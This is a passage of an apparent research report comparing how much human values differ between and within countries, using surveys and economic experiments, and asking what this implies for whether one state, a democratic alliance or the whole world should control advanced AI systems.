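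### Value types in Europe

Magun and colleagues looked for types of people in the answers that 61,299 people in 33 European countries gave to 21 of Schwartz's portraits, mostly in 2008 and 2009. Using *latent class analysis*, they assumed that the population was a mixture of hidden types, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimated which type each respondent most probably belonged to. They did not take nationality into account. Six types fitted the data, and adding a seventh did not improve the fit.

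- Type 1 (10% of Europeans) puts concern for others well above personal success and prefers independence and novelty to security and tradition.
- Type 2 (9%) is also much more concerned with others than with success, but has the strongest preference for security and tradition.
- Type 3 (15%) has the strongest preference for others over success and leans only slightly towards tradition.
- Type 4 (38%) has weak preferences of every kind.
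- Type 5 (23%) moderately prefers tradition to novelty and others to success.
- Type 6 (5%) is the only one that puts success and power above concern for others, and it also likes novelty.

All six types occurred in all 33 countries, but their frequencies varied widely. Type 3 made up 36% of French people and 4% of Russians. Types 1 and 3 together made up 45% of people in the Nordic countries, 41% in Western Europe, 16% in the Mediterranean countries and 12% in the post-communist ones. Richer countries tended to have a larger share of people in these two types (a correlation of 0.85).

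Suppose everyone of types 1 and 3 supports a proposal, along with a fifth of everyone else. It would pass with 56% of the vote in the Nordic countries and fail with 30% in the post-communist ones, even though every type is present in both regions.

The presence of every type in every country is less impressive than it sounds, because six types for a whole continent are broad, and a finer classification would probably leave some types missing from some countries. In several countries a type made up only 1% or 2% of the population, and since the method assigns people by probability, some of those few may be misclassified. Magun and colleagues also think that types 2 and 4 partly reflect habits of giving strong or weak ratings, although the pattern of answers is also meaningful. The data are European, so a type that is common in Nigeria or Indonesia but very rare in Europe could not have emerged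 from them.

### One ruler, a council or an electorate

Researchers who emphasise individuals and those who emphasise nations can both be right about the same data, because they answer different questions. Variation between individuals is relevant to which views are present, while national averages are relevant to what groups decide. A vote or a compromise combines many people's views, much as averaging survey answers does, so how much nationality matters depends on how many people take part in a decision.

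Suppose a group of people chosen at random from one country makes a decision by averaging their positions. The table, calculated with the formula for test items, shows how much of the variation in decisions among all such groups, whatever their country, comes from nationality.

| People who decide | 10% between-country share | 30% between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 12 | 57% | 84% |
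| 100 | 92% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99% | more than 99% |

National averages are equally far apart in every row, but the difference between one group of compatriots and another shrinks. If a single person controlled the most powerful AI systems, that person's character and opinions would matter much more than their nationality. If a large electorate controlled them, replacing its members with other citizens of the same country would change almost nothing, while replacing them with citizens of another country could reverse the result.

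These figures depend on random selection and an equal say for everyone. In a group of a hundred members of one party, personal quirks would largely cancel out, but the group's average would still reflect what party members share, which could be far from their country's average.

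## Experiments and choice tasks across countries

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people rating statements. People can give a high rating without giving anything up, and they may judge themselves against their neighbours. Economists try to avoid both problems by asking people to give up one thing for another, such as 100 euros today for 154 euros in a year. On most of these tasks, nationality explains about a tenth of the variation, much as it does for personal values. But on some tasks, most people in one country choose the opposite of what most people in another choose.

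### Patience, risk and generosity

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Global Preferences Survey, which Gallup added to its 2012 world poll. The survey covers 80,000 people in 76 countries that together have about 90% of the world's population.

To choose the questions, Falk and colleagues first had 409 German undergraduates make decisions about real money in a laboratory. The same students then answered many possible survey questions, and the researchers kept the ones that best predicted their decisions in the laboratory. Most of the resulting measures combine a concrete but hypothetical choice with a self-rating from 0 to 10.

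To measure patience, the interviewer asks respondents to choose between 100 euros today and 154 euros in a year. Those who choose the money today are next offered 185 euros for waiting, while those who choose to wait are offered only 125. Five such questions place each respondent at one of 32 levels of patience. The amounts are scaled to each country's median income.

| Preference | Concrete choice | Weight of the choice | Between-country share |
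|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | Money now or more in a year | 71% | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected 1,000 euros to donate | 64% | 12.3% |
| Returning favours | Which gift to give a helpful stranger | 52% | 12.0% |
| Risk-taking | A sure sum or a 50% chance of a prize | 47% | 9.0% |
| Trust | None | 0% | 8.2% |
| Punishing unfairness | None | 0% | 7.0% |

The more a measure relies on a concrete choice, the larger its between-country share. Reference-group effects would produce this pattern. People can answer "How willing are you to take revenge?" by comparing themselves with their compatriots, but an offer of 154 euros in a year is the same whatever their neighbours would do. However, six preferences are too few to confirm this explanation. Countries may simply differ more in patience than in trust, and a series of five choices probably contains less random error than one rating.

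Patience also shows the clearest geographical pattern. The ten countries with the highest average patience are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. People in the United States, Canada and Australia average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean, while South Americans average 0.21 below it. If answers follow bell curves, about 78% of people in the three English-speaking countries are more patient than the median person worldwide.

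Some of that gap may reflect circumstances. When the researchers tested the questions in 22 countries, people who had lived through high inflation said they would always take the money immediately. The final version tells respondents to assume that prices will not change, but someone who has seen banks fail may still doubt that the later payment would arrive. After the test, the researchers also replaced the word "lottery", which troubled some Muslim participants, with "draw". The test involved only 10 to 15 people per country, so it could have missed other misunderstandings. Still, the answers predict behaviour outside Germany. In almost all countries, patient people are more likely to save and altruistic people are more likely to donate.

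For each preference, about four in five pairs of countries differed by a statistically significant amount. But with 1,000 people per country, even a small gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation is significant, and the distributions of two countries that far apart still overlap by 95%.

Random error in the answers makes all the between-country shares in the table too low. Falk and colleagues note that when people answer single questions like these twice, their answers typically correlate at 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for that would raise the share for patience from 13.5% to between 23% and 27%. Even at a much more pessimistic correlation of 0.33, the share would be about 41%, so the researchers are confident that most of the variation lies within countries. But if the share is 27%, a country one between-country standard deviation above the average would have 73% of its people above the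 world median, compared with 65% if the share is 13.5%.

### Dividing money between near and far

The moral circles in an earlier section showed how much concern people have in total, but not whom they would put first. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked about priorities directly in *Universalism*. In 2020 and 2021, Gallup interviewers asked 63,788 people in 60 countries to imagine earning 1,000 dollars and having to divide it all between two other people with the same standard of living.

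Some questions paired a stranger from the respondent's own country with someone closer, such as a relative, a friend or a person of the same religion. Another paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world. A respondent's universalism score is the average percentage they gave to the more distant person, so 50 means an equal split.

About 27% of people split the money equally, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person. Country explained 8.4% of the variation. National averages ranged from around 26 in China, India and Israel to 46 in Ethiopia. That 20-point gap is about ten times the gap between women and men in the same country, or between older and younger people. Contrary to a popular theory in cultural psychology, rich Western countries were not unusually universalist. Richer countries in general scored slightly lower than poorer ones.

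The researchers asked half of the respondents what they would do and the other half what they thought was morally right. On average, the amounts differed by less than one percentage point. Most people who favour those close to them therefore seem to think they should, which makes the scores better evidence about values than if people had thought it was wrong.

The low share of 8.4% is easy to misread, because who counts as a compatriot in the universalism score depends on the respondent's country. In the average country, people gave 62.5% of the money to the compatriot and 37.5% to the person from anywhere in the world. An American and a Nigerian who both divide the money this way get the same score, but they favour people from different countries.

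Suppose countries A and B have equal populations, and people in each give an average of 62.5% to a compatriot and the rest to a citizen of the other country, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each country.

1. Both countries have the same average universalism score, so the between-country share is zero.
2. Now measure how much each person gives to the citizen of A. The average is 62.5% in A and 37.5% in B.
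3. The between-country variance is 12.5², or 156, and the within-country variance is 20², or 400. The share is 156/556, or 28%.

So people in different countries can agree completely on a principle and still disagree about who should get the money. If AI made one country enormously rich, its citizens might favour themselves just as much as people elsewhere would in their place, but that similarity would do little to help people elsewhere.

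The data also contain some mistakes. In 11% of the decisions, people gave less to the closer person than to the stranger. Respondents who favored strangers most in these decisions were less likely to say they had recently helped a stranger, which suggests that interviewers or respondents often mixed up the two recipients. Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents, and most of their results were similar without this correction.

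Hypothetical gifts may be more generous than real ones. In the United States, answers to these questions correlated strongly with choices about real money and with donations to charity, but nobody has run the same checks in all 60 countries. In rich Western countries, universalists tend to favour immigration and help for the poor abroad, but in low- and middle-income countries the scores explain very little about people's political views.

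### Luck and merit

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with about 65,000 people in 60 countries. Each participant decided how to divide real money between two workers whom the researchers had hired online. One worker was due to receive 6 dollars (adjusted for local prices) and the other nothing. The participant could keep this split, change it to 4.50 and 1.50 dollars, or give each worker 3 dollars.

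The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions:

- *Luck*: a lottery had decided who got the money.
- *Merit*: the more productive worker got the money.
- *Cost*: a lottery had decided, and half of any money taken from the winner would be lost.

Participants gained nothing from either outcome, so self-interest could not influence their choices. They also knew exactly where the inequality came from. An ordinary survey question about redistribution cannot separate people's principles from their beliefs about what causes inequality. Two people may both think that only hard work justifies higher pay, yet disagree about taxes because one believes the rich worked hard and the other believes they were lucky.

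The researchers measured inequality as the difference between the two workers' payments divided by their sum. This measure is 1 if the participant changes nothing and 0 if the workers are paid equally. In the draft results, participants accepted much more inequality when it came from merit instead of luck, by 0.26 on average. The cost of redistribution had a much smaller effect (0.05).

Countries disagreed most about luck. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from the lottery and Chinese participants the most, while the United States ranked 28th of the 60 countries. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* reports that Norwegians most often chose to share the money. In China and India, the majority opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the version the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in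 September 2026. These two countries contain about a third of humanity, so a count of countries would greatly understate how many people accept inequality from luck.

*Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) uses these choices to estimate how common three views of fairness are. Egalitarians reject inequality whether it comes from luck or performance, meritocrats accept it only when it comes from performance, and libertarians accept it in both cases. If 30% of a country's participants leave the lottery result unequal and 75% leave the merit result unequal, the estimate is 30% libertarians, 25% egalitarians and 45% meritocrats. The method assumes that nobody accepts inequality from luck but rejects it from merit.

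On this measure, the United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has more libertarians and Norway has more egalitarians. Meritocrats are much less common in China, India and many poorer countries. Their share rises with national income (a correlation of 0.62), so a group of rich countries would include all three views but have a larger share of meritocrats than the world as a whole.

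Participants in the global study made only one choice each, which makes random error a bigger problem than in a long questionnaire. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B think the lucky worker should keep the money. Then 4% of the variation lies between the countries. If one person in five picks the opposite of what they believe, the recorded figures become 56% and 44%, and the between-country share falls to 1.4%. Random errors on a yes-or-no choice pull every country's result towards an even split, so real majorities may be larger than recorded ones.

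The exact ranking of countries also depends on the experiment's design. In an earlier experiment, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations. Merit also affected Americans' choices more (about 20 points on a 100-point scale) than Norwegians' (about 15), whereas in the global study it affected Norwegians' choices more.

Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that people may understand "luck" differently because some cultures see meaning in everything that happens. A Chinese participant who leaves the lottery result alone might therefore not see it as arbitrary. A follow-up study of how adults divide rewards between children suggests another reason. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that adults in Shanghai were more convinced than Norwegians that children should learn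 that life is not always fair. Those who agreed more strongly were also more willing to leave the children with unequal rewards. If this explanation is right, some of the gap comes from different ideas about what helps a child rather than about fairness.

Six dollars is also a small sum. Someone who lets a stranger keep 6 dollars won by luck may object if luck gives a company or a country control of most of the world's wealth, and no experiment can offer stakes that large.

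The choices nevertheless relate to politics. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) found that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in the United States and five European countries differed widely in their support for taxes and transfers. In the global data, people who thought the rich owed their position to luck or family background also wanted more redistribution, but these beliefs were unrelated to how they divided the workers' pay. The United States was near the middle of the ranking for luck, yet it was the most striking exception to the widespread support for more redistribution. A country can therefore have fairly typical principles and still vote for unusual policies.

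### Runaway cars and trolleys

The best-known international experiment on moral choices is the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Awad and colleagues described its results in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors saw two accidents and chose which one should happen. For example, the car could stay on course and hit three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill its two young passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

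The website collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Three preferences were strongest worldwide: sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their strength varied, however. When the researchers grouped 130 countries by their average choices, three clusters emerged:

- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for saving the young is weaker there.
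- A Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries and some with French influence. The preference for saving the young is stronger there, and the preference for humans over pets is weaker.

Because the clusters come from national averages, they do not show how much people within each country disagree.

In these scenarios, people have to rank things they could endorse together on a questionnaire. Almost everyone would agree that the lives of old people and children both matter, so a rating scale would record no conflict. But the dilemmas are artificial. Drivers almost never know who will die, and people who choose to save a doctor over a homeless person on a screen may oppose any law requiring cars to do the same.

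The participants were also volunteers who had found the website, mostly young, male and university-educated. An internet user in rural Pakistan is probably less typical of Pakistan than a Danish internet user is of Denmark. As with the student samples in earlier surveys, it is hard to tell whether this selection makes the between-country share too high or too low.

In a 2020 follow-up, Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem, in which one death would save five people. In the first version, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In the second, the diverted trolley stops only because it hits that person. In the third, someone pushes a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. People in every country found the first version the most acceptable and the third the least, but approval of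 each sacrifice varied considerably between countries and was generally lower in Eastern ones. Two countries can therefore rank the three acts in the same order even if most people would allow the push in only one of them.

### Choices compared with questionnaires

Choice tasks give between-country shares of 7% to 13.5% for the six economic preferences and 8.4% for universalism, close to those from questionnaires on similar subjects. For trust, the most direct comparison, the share is 8.2% in the Global Preferences Survey and averages 11% across the trust questions in the World Values Survey (WVS). Vague rating scales alone are therefore unlikely to explain the low shares for personal values.

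The two methods agree much less about which countries are unusual. Falk and colleagues compared their national averages with the closest WVS questions and found correlations of 0.49 for trust, 0.20 for altruism and 0.09 for patience. The closest WVS question to patience is whether children should learn thrift, and a parent can value thrift without being willing to wait a year for an extra 54 euros. A country that looks typical on one measure of generosity may not look typical on another, which makes it harder to judge whose decisions would come closest to humanity's.

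None of these experiments covers sexuality or religious authority, where attitude surveys find the largest differences between countries. Although researchers can pay a worker 3 dollars instead of 6, they cannot let participants decide whether a real stranger may marry or leave a religion. The low between-country shares in choice tasks therefore give no reason to expect lower shares on those subjects than the surveys found.

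## What one state or a democratic alliance would include

A single AI project could answer to Americans alone, to the citizens of the United States and its close allies, to the citizens of all democracies, or to everyone. These groups differ enormously in size, and also in which views most of their members hold.

### Who would belong

In a footnote, Forethought names the eight countries it thinks most likely to join a multilateral project. The United States leads in AI. Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia are its security allies, and Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are critical to the chip supply chain. The United States has nearly half of the group's combined population.

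Which countries count as democracies depends on who rates them. The most detailed ratings come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. It calls a country an electoral democracy if it has free and fair multiparty elections and enough freedom of expression and association. In a liberal democracy, courts and the legislature also constrain the government, and the law protects civil liberties. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 electoral and liberal democracies in total at the end of 2025.

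Brazil is one of them, but India, Indonesia and Mexico are not. V-Dem classes all three as electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections but fall short on fairness or basic freedoms. India has been in this category since 2017, and The Wire (2025) reports that its reclassification sharply reduced the share of humanity living in electoral democracies.

| Who controls the project | Population | Share of humanity |
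|---|---|---|
| United States | 343 million | 4% |
| United States and seven likely allies | 760 million | 9% |
| All 87 democracies | 2.2 billion | 26% |
| All democracies plus India, Indonesia and Mexico | 4.1 billion | 50% |
| Whole world | 8.2 billion | 100% |

Some of the classifications are uncertain. Indonesia and Mexico are so close to the threshold that measurement error could explain why they fall below it, and Nigeria and Kenya are just above it. India is not a borderline case. Allowing for measurement error, Nord and colleagues put the number of democracies between 74 and 95.

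A stricter rule that admitted only liberal democracies would limit the alliance to representing about 600 million people and exclude the United States, the leading AI developer. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and the United Kingdom and Canada are also now only electoral democracies.

### Comparing each group with the world

The next table compares the groups on religion, homosexuality and authoritarian rule. The religious percentages are rough estimates that combine national figures, and the figures on homosexuality come from the surveys discussed earlier. The last row gives the share of people who think rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country.

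| | United States | Eight likely allies | All democracies | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 64% | 48% | 57% | 29% |
| Muslim | 1% | 2% | 11% | 26% |
| Hindu | 1% | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| No religion | 30% | 38% | 20% | 24% |
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 44% | 59% in Australia | from 2% in Nigeria to 80% in Sweden | 23% in the average country |
| Strong leader or military rule is good | 32% | 31% | about 42% | 64% in 24 countries |

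Every view in the table is present in the United States. The country has more than three million Hindus, and about 85 million American adults approve of at least one kind of authoritarian rule. But people counted under the same label may think differently. Most American Hindus are immigrants from India or their children, and many of the immigrants came on skilled-worker visas, so their views are probably a poor guide to those of a Hindu farmer in Bihar.

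The proportions are much further from the world's. Muslims are about 26 times as common in the world as in the United States, and about ten times as common as in the eight-country alliance. Widening control to all democracies would raise the Muslim share to about 11%, but more than half of the Muslims this would add are Nigerian. If Nigeria's V-Dem score fell just below the threshold for democracy, the share would drop to about 5%. Christians would be over-represented in all of these groups.

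Some majorities would also change. No religion has a majority worldwide, but Christians have one in the United States and in the democracies as a whole. More Americans accept homosexuality than reject it, while a majority rejects it in most countries with data. Across the 24 countries surveyed, a majority approves of authoritarian rule, but this is not true in any of the three smaller groups.

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* found that majorities in all 24 countries surveyed, including India and Indonesia, think government by elected representatives is a good system. A project whose charter required elected government would therefore have wide support, even though voters in different countries would probably elect representatives with very different views on religion and sex.

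### Support for strong leaders and military rule

Forethought argues that global democratic control might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites the table's last row, which shows 64% support across 24 countries and 31% in the eight likely members of an alliance.

Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) draws on interviews with about 31,000 people conducted between February and May 2023. Respondents judged several systems of government separately, including one in which "a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the ..." and one in which the military rules the country. Pew classifies people as supporters of authoritarian rule if they called at least one of these two systems a good way to govern their own country.

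Pew's overall figure is also 31%, but this is the median of the 24 countries and matches Forethought's figure for the eight allies only by coincidence. Forethought's 64% cannot be a simple average of countries either. Given that median, about half the countries must be at or below 31%, and none is above India's 85%, so the average is at most (31 + 85) / 2, or 58%.

Weighting by population does produce a figure of about 64%. India has about 42% of the people in the surveyed countries, so it contributes 35 of the 64 percentage points. Without India, the figure would be about 49%. Removing Indonesia (77%) and Mexico (71%) as well leaves about 42%, which is the estimate for democracies in the table. (Hungary, the only other autocracy surveyed, is too small to affect it.)

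Population weights make sense for predicting a global vote in which everyone has an equal say. Even then, the 64% is less alarming than it looks, because people could approve of more than one system. Since 85% of Indians approved of authoritarian rule and more than half approved of representative democracy, at least 35% approved of both. They might well choose democracy if they had to pick one.

Some respondents may tend to agree with whatever an interviewer describes. About two thirds of Indians approved of a strong leader, roughly eight in ten approved of rule by experts and, ThePrint reports, 72% approved of military rule. Interviewers also questioned people in person in India, Indonesia and Mexico, while most respondents in rich countries answered by telephone or online.

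A habit of agreeing cannot explain everything, however. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, only 47% of Indonesians said it was important that opposition parties can operate freely, compared with 93% of Swedes. If Indonesians simply agreed more readily, they should have endorsed free opposition parties more often too. Across the surveyed countries, support for authoritarian rule was higher where fewer people valued a free opposition.

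Pew also asked people what would improve democracy in their country. Almost nobody proposed replacing democracy, and the share who did reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. These figures may understate support for replacing it, because in about half the countries, supporters of authoritarian rule were much less likely than other people to suggest anything.

The split follows average income more closely than it follows the line between democracies and autocracies. Counterpoint gives figures of 67% for Kenya, 66% for South Africa and 57% for Brazil, all of which V-Dem counts as democracies. Support for a strong leader tends to be lower in countries with higher GDP per person, though it is higher in the United States than the country's wealth would suggest.

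Rich democracies also have many supporters of authoritarian rule. The Independent reports that 37% of people in the United Kingdom support it. Support there is 47% among people with below-median incomes and 27% among those with higher incomes. In the United States, support is higher among adults under 30 (38%) than among those aged 65 and over (26%). Since 2017, approval of a strong leader has risen in eight of the 22 countries with earlier data, including the likely alliance members Germany and South Korea, and fallen in four.

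The 24 countries contain only about 43% of humanity and exclude China, Pakistan and the Gulf states. Adding the missing countries would not necessarily lower the 64%. In an earlier survey, Pew Research Center (2017) found that unconstrained leaders were particularly popular in Russia, Turkey and the Philippines, and that at least half of respondents in Vietnam approved of military rule.

More importantly, the question was about the respondent's own country. An Indian who would trust a strong Indian leader may be horrified if an American or Chinese leader had the same powers over India. The survey gives some reason to think that a world electorate would care less about courts and parliaments than the eight allies' citizens do, but it did not measure support for authoritarian world government.

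### Adding India or ten European states

To make the project more representative, the eight allies could admit either India or the ten most populous European Union members not already in the alliance (France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Romania, Belgium, Czechia, Portugal, Sweden and Greece).

| Alliance | Population | Hindu | Muslim | Strong leader or military rule is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight likely allies | 760 million | 1% | 2% | 31% |
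| With ten more European states | 1.04 billion | 1% | 3% | 25% if all ten are like Sweden |
| With India | 2.2 billion | 53% | 11% | 67% |

Adding the ten European states would barely change the alliance's religious composition. Pew did not survey all ten. But even if support for authoritarian rule in each were as low as Sweden's 8%, the lowest of the 24 countries surveyed, the alliance's figure would fall by only about 6 points. Adding India would more than double the alliance's figure, producing a majority in support of authoritarian rule.

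The main reason is India's population of about 1.46 billion, which is nearly twice that of the eight allies together and about five times that of the ten European states. India's cultural distance from the United States is smaller than Sweden's or Japan's. But when votes are proportional to population, India's moderate difference has more effect than a bigger difference in a small country.

India would also bring more internal variety that is new to the alliance than the ten European states would. Its regions differ from one another far more than American regions do, and Hindus and Indian Muslims are large groups that the alliance almost completely lacks. India's national averages on many questions are fairly close to those of other countries, perhaps because groups with opposing views partly cancel out.

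But admitting India would still leave the alliance unrepresentative in some respects. Hindus, heavily under-represented without India, would make up 53% of its population, compared with 15% of humanity. The share of people with no religion would drop from about 38% to 13%, compared with 24% worldwide. Correcting both imbalances would mean admitting more large countries, such as China, Indonesia and Pakistan, none of which V-Dem rates as a democracy.

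All of this assumes one person, one vote. Forethought instead proposes fixed voting weights for each country, partly because a country could otherwise gain power by rapidly increasing its population, including its digital citizens. If India's representatives voted in proportion to its citizens' views, India would need about 35% of the votes to raise the alliance's support for authoritarian rule from 31% to a majority. With 10% of the votes, it would raise that support only to about 36%. The alliance could therefore admit India and still decide most questions as before.

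The weight given to each country also affects whether humanity appears to want a world government. Ghassim and Pauli, in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. International majorities rejected a world government only when the question didn't specify what kind and the analysis weighted every country equally.

### How national values have moved apart

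A comparison based on today's surveys may not stay accurate for long. World Values Survey data from 76 countries show that national averages moved further apart between 1981 and 2022. The data cover 406,185 people and 40 questions asked in all seven waves, and the method is simple:

1. Convert the answers to each question to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Calculate each country's average in each wave.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of these national averages. If it rises from one wave to the next, countries are moving apart on that question.

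Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The seven largest changes all concerned personal freedom or obedience: whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and whether children should learn to obey. Between the first and last waves, the standard deviation of national averages rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience.

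Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Between their first and most recent surveys, the share of people who chose it as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. More often, Western countries changed more than others did. In Canada, the average rating for homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between about 2000 and 2020. In Hong Kong, which was about as rich, it rose from 0.29 to 0.44. Both became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half.

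A 141% rise in the standard deviation multiplies the between-country variance by about 5.8. If 31% of the variation in views on homosexuality lies between countries today, and the variation within countries has stayed the same, the between-country share would have been about 7% at the start. In the earlier bell-curve example, that would have meant a vote of about 61 to 39 instead of 75 to 25.

This calculation probably exaggerates the change, because the first wave covered far fewer countries, which were probably also less varied. A fairer test compares the same 33 countries in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Their averages lay further from the median country's in both later decades than in the 1990s. The distance did not differ significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s, so the divergence may have slowed or stopped.

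Richer countries' values tended to be further from the median. This was true in Europe, but not reliably in Asia or Africa. The citizens of an alliance of rich Western countries would therefore have views on sexuality, divorce and obedience that are less typical of the world now than in the 1980s. Japan and South Korea, which have almost a quarter of the eight allies' population, would offset this somewhat, because rich East Asian countries have only partly followed the West on these subjects.

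At the same time, neighbouring countries became more alike. The link between geographical closeness and similarity in values roughly doubled between the first and last waves, from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale. Adding more European countries to a mostly Western alliance would therefore probably add fewer new national outlooks than it would have 40 years ago.

Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, growing in some and shrinking in others. A Western alliance could therefore have kept much of its internal variety while its average values moved away from the world's.

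These changes took only a few decades, which is a reason not to fix an alliance's membership and voting weights permanently. Forethought recommends an interim arrangement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years. But if only the original members renegotiate it, the new arrangement will not correct for any further drift between their citizens' values and everyone else's.

### China and the Gulf states

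The same comparison applies to countries that few people in the West would want in control. China has about 1.4 billion people, or 17% of humanity, which is four times the American share and more than Forethought's eight allies combined. By the argument that most variation lies within countries, China should also contain most of humanity's range of values.

China looks somewhat less typical than the United States on cultural distance. Of the nine other countries in the earlier table, seven, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, are further from China than from the United States. Vietnam and Egypt are closer to China. But the table covers only some countries, and the result varies by subject.

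China may be more typical than the United States in its views on homosexuality. Acceptance is 7% in China, 44% in the United States and 23% in the average country, and weighting countries by population would probably bring the world figure closer to China's. China is far from typical on religion. About nine in ten Chinese people have no formal religious affiliation, compared with about a quarter of humanity, although the country has tens of millions of Christians and Muslims.

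The six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain) have about 60 million people, less than 1% of humanity. Nearly all their citizens are Muslim, so they would represent a religion with few followers in the eight allies. Their residents are much more varied than their citizens, because migrants make up about half the population and include millions of Hindus and Christians from India and the Philippines. Most of these migrants have little prospect of citizenship. A survey of residents would include the migrants' views, but Gulf governments have little reason to act on them.

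The comparison can't be made for the question about strong leaders because Pew's 2023 survey included neither China nor any Gulf state. Even if it had, respondents there could have overstated their approval of one-party rule or monarchy out of fear.

If diversity were the only criterion, some unattractive partnerships would rank highly. The United States and Saudi Arabia probably lie on opposite sides of the world average on religion and sexuality. If each country were weighted equally, the two could cover more of humanity's range on these subjects than the eight allies do.

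Anyone who accepts American control because the United States contains most human outlooks therefore needs another reason to object to Chinese control. The obvious one is political, since Nord and colleagues class China and all six Gulf monarchies as closed autocracies, where citizens cannot replace the government in a multiparty election. This would matter to Chinese citizens who disagree with their rulers, but people in Nigeria or Brazil could not vote out either a Chinese or an American government.

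## How much of a country's diversity reaches its leaders and its AI systems

A country can contain nearly every human outlook and still have leaders who share only a few of them. Elections, parties and appointments determine which outlooks reach the government. If the government acts through AI systems, the people who train those systems also influence whose values affect everyone else.

### How elections, parties and appointments narrow the range

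Majority rule can leave a large minority without representation. Suppose 60% of voters in every district support a policy, and people vote on that issue alone. If each district elects one member, every member will support the policy, and the other 40% of voters will have nobody in the legislature. Real elections are less extreme, but they can still turn a modest lead into a large majority. In the United Kingdom's 2024 election, Labour won 63% of the seats with 33.7% of the vote. Proportional systems give minorities more seats, though the governing parties can still outvote them.

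Parties can also move leaders away from the centre. Suppose voters' positions form a bell curve, one party's supporters are all above the median and the other's all below it, and each party nominates its median supporter. Each nominee is then 0.67 standard deviations from the national median. If 10% of the variance lies between countries, a country one between-country standard deviation from the world average is only 0.33 within-country standard deviations from it, so a change of party could matter more than a change of country. If the share is 30%, the distance is 0.65, and the two would matter about equally.

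In practice, nominees move back towards the centre to compete for undecided voters. This brings the government closer to the typical voter, but people far from the centre may have no serious candidate who shares their views.

Delegation narrows the range further. A party with 51% of the seats can require its members to vote as most of them decide, so 26% of legislators can decide the law. If each of them won 51% of the vote in a district of equal size, they owe their seats to about 13% of voters. Appointments can be even more selective. If one of the nominees above becomes president and picks advisers only from people within half a standard deviation of the president's position, 31% of the country qualifies, but the advisers' positions would have only about 8% of the country's variance.

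Legislators differ visibly from voters. In the US Congress that took office in January 2025, nearly 90% of members were Christian, compared with 64% of the population. Only a few called themselves humanist or religiously unaffiliated, although about 30% of Americans have no religion. Women held just over a quarter of the seats, but this gap may affect values less than the religious one, because women's and men's answers to the World Values Survey (WVS) overlap by 97% on average.

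These figures describe who the legislators are, which is weaker evidence than how they vote. To keep the seat, a Christian member who represents a secular city may vote much as its residents want.

### AI experts and the public

American AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the US public. Pew Research Center (2025) compared the experts' views with those of 5,410 US adults it surveyed in August 2024. It found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts were also more likely to be more excited than concerned about AI in daily life (47%, compared with 11% of the public), while 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited.

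If opinions form bell curves, each of these gaps is about 1.1 standard deviations. That is almost three times the average gap between two countries in the WVS, although we expect people to differ most from the public on the subject they chose as a career.

The questions also measure expectations and feelings about AI more than values. Experts may be more optimistic because they know more, or because their income depends on the technology. But both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would not go far enough. The survey also does not show what the heads of AI companies think, and they have much more influence than a typical expert.

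### Are officials a random sample?

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a 2025 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, began with a question from someone who was neither an American nor a Chinese citizen. They asked why an outsider should agree with the many people in the AI industry who assume that AGI controlled by the US government would be better than AGI controlled by the Chinese Communist Party.

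One participant warned against treating a country as if everyone in it had the same values, because people vary more within countries than between them. The disruptive new company that cared about free software was Chinese, but the participant took this as evidence that both China and the United States have a wide range of people, not that China is the more libertarian of the two.

The participant then gave the counterargument that individual differences can average out in large groups such as bureaucracies. A hundred random Americans writing a constitution for AI would probably care more about political self-determination, and less about political unity, than a hundred random Chinese people would.

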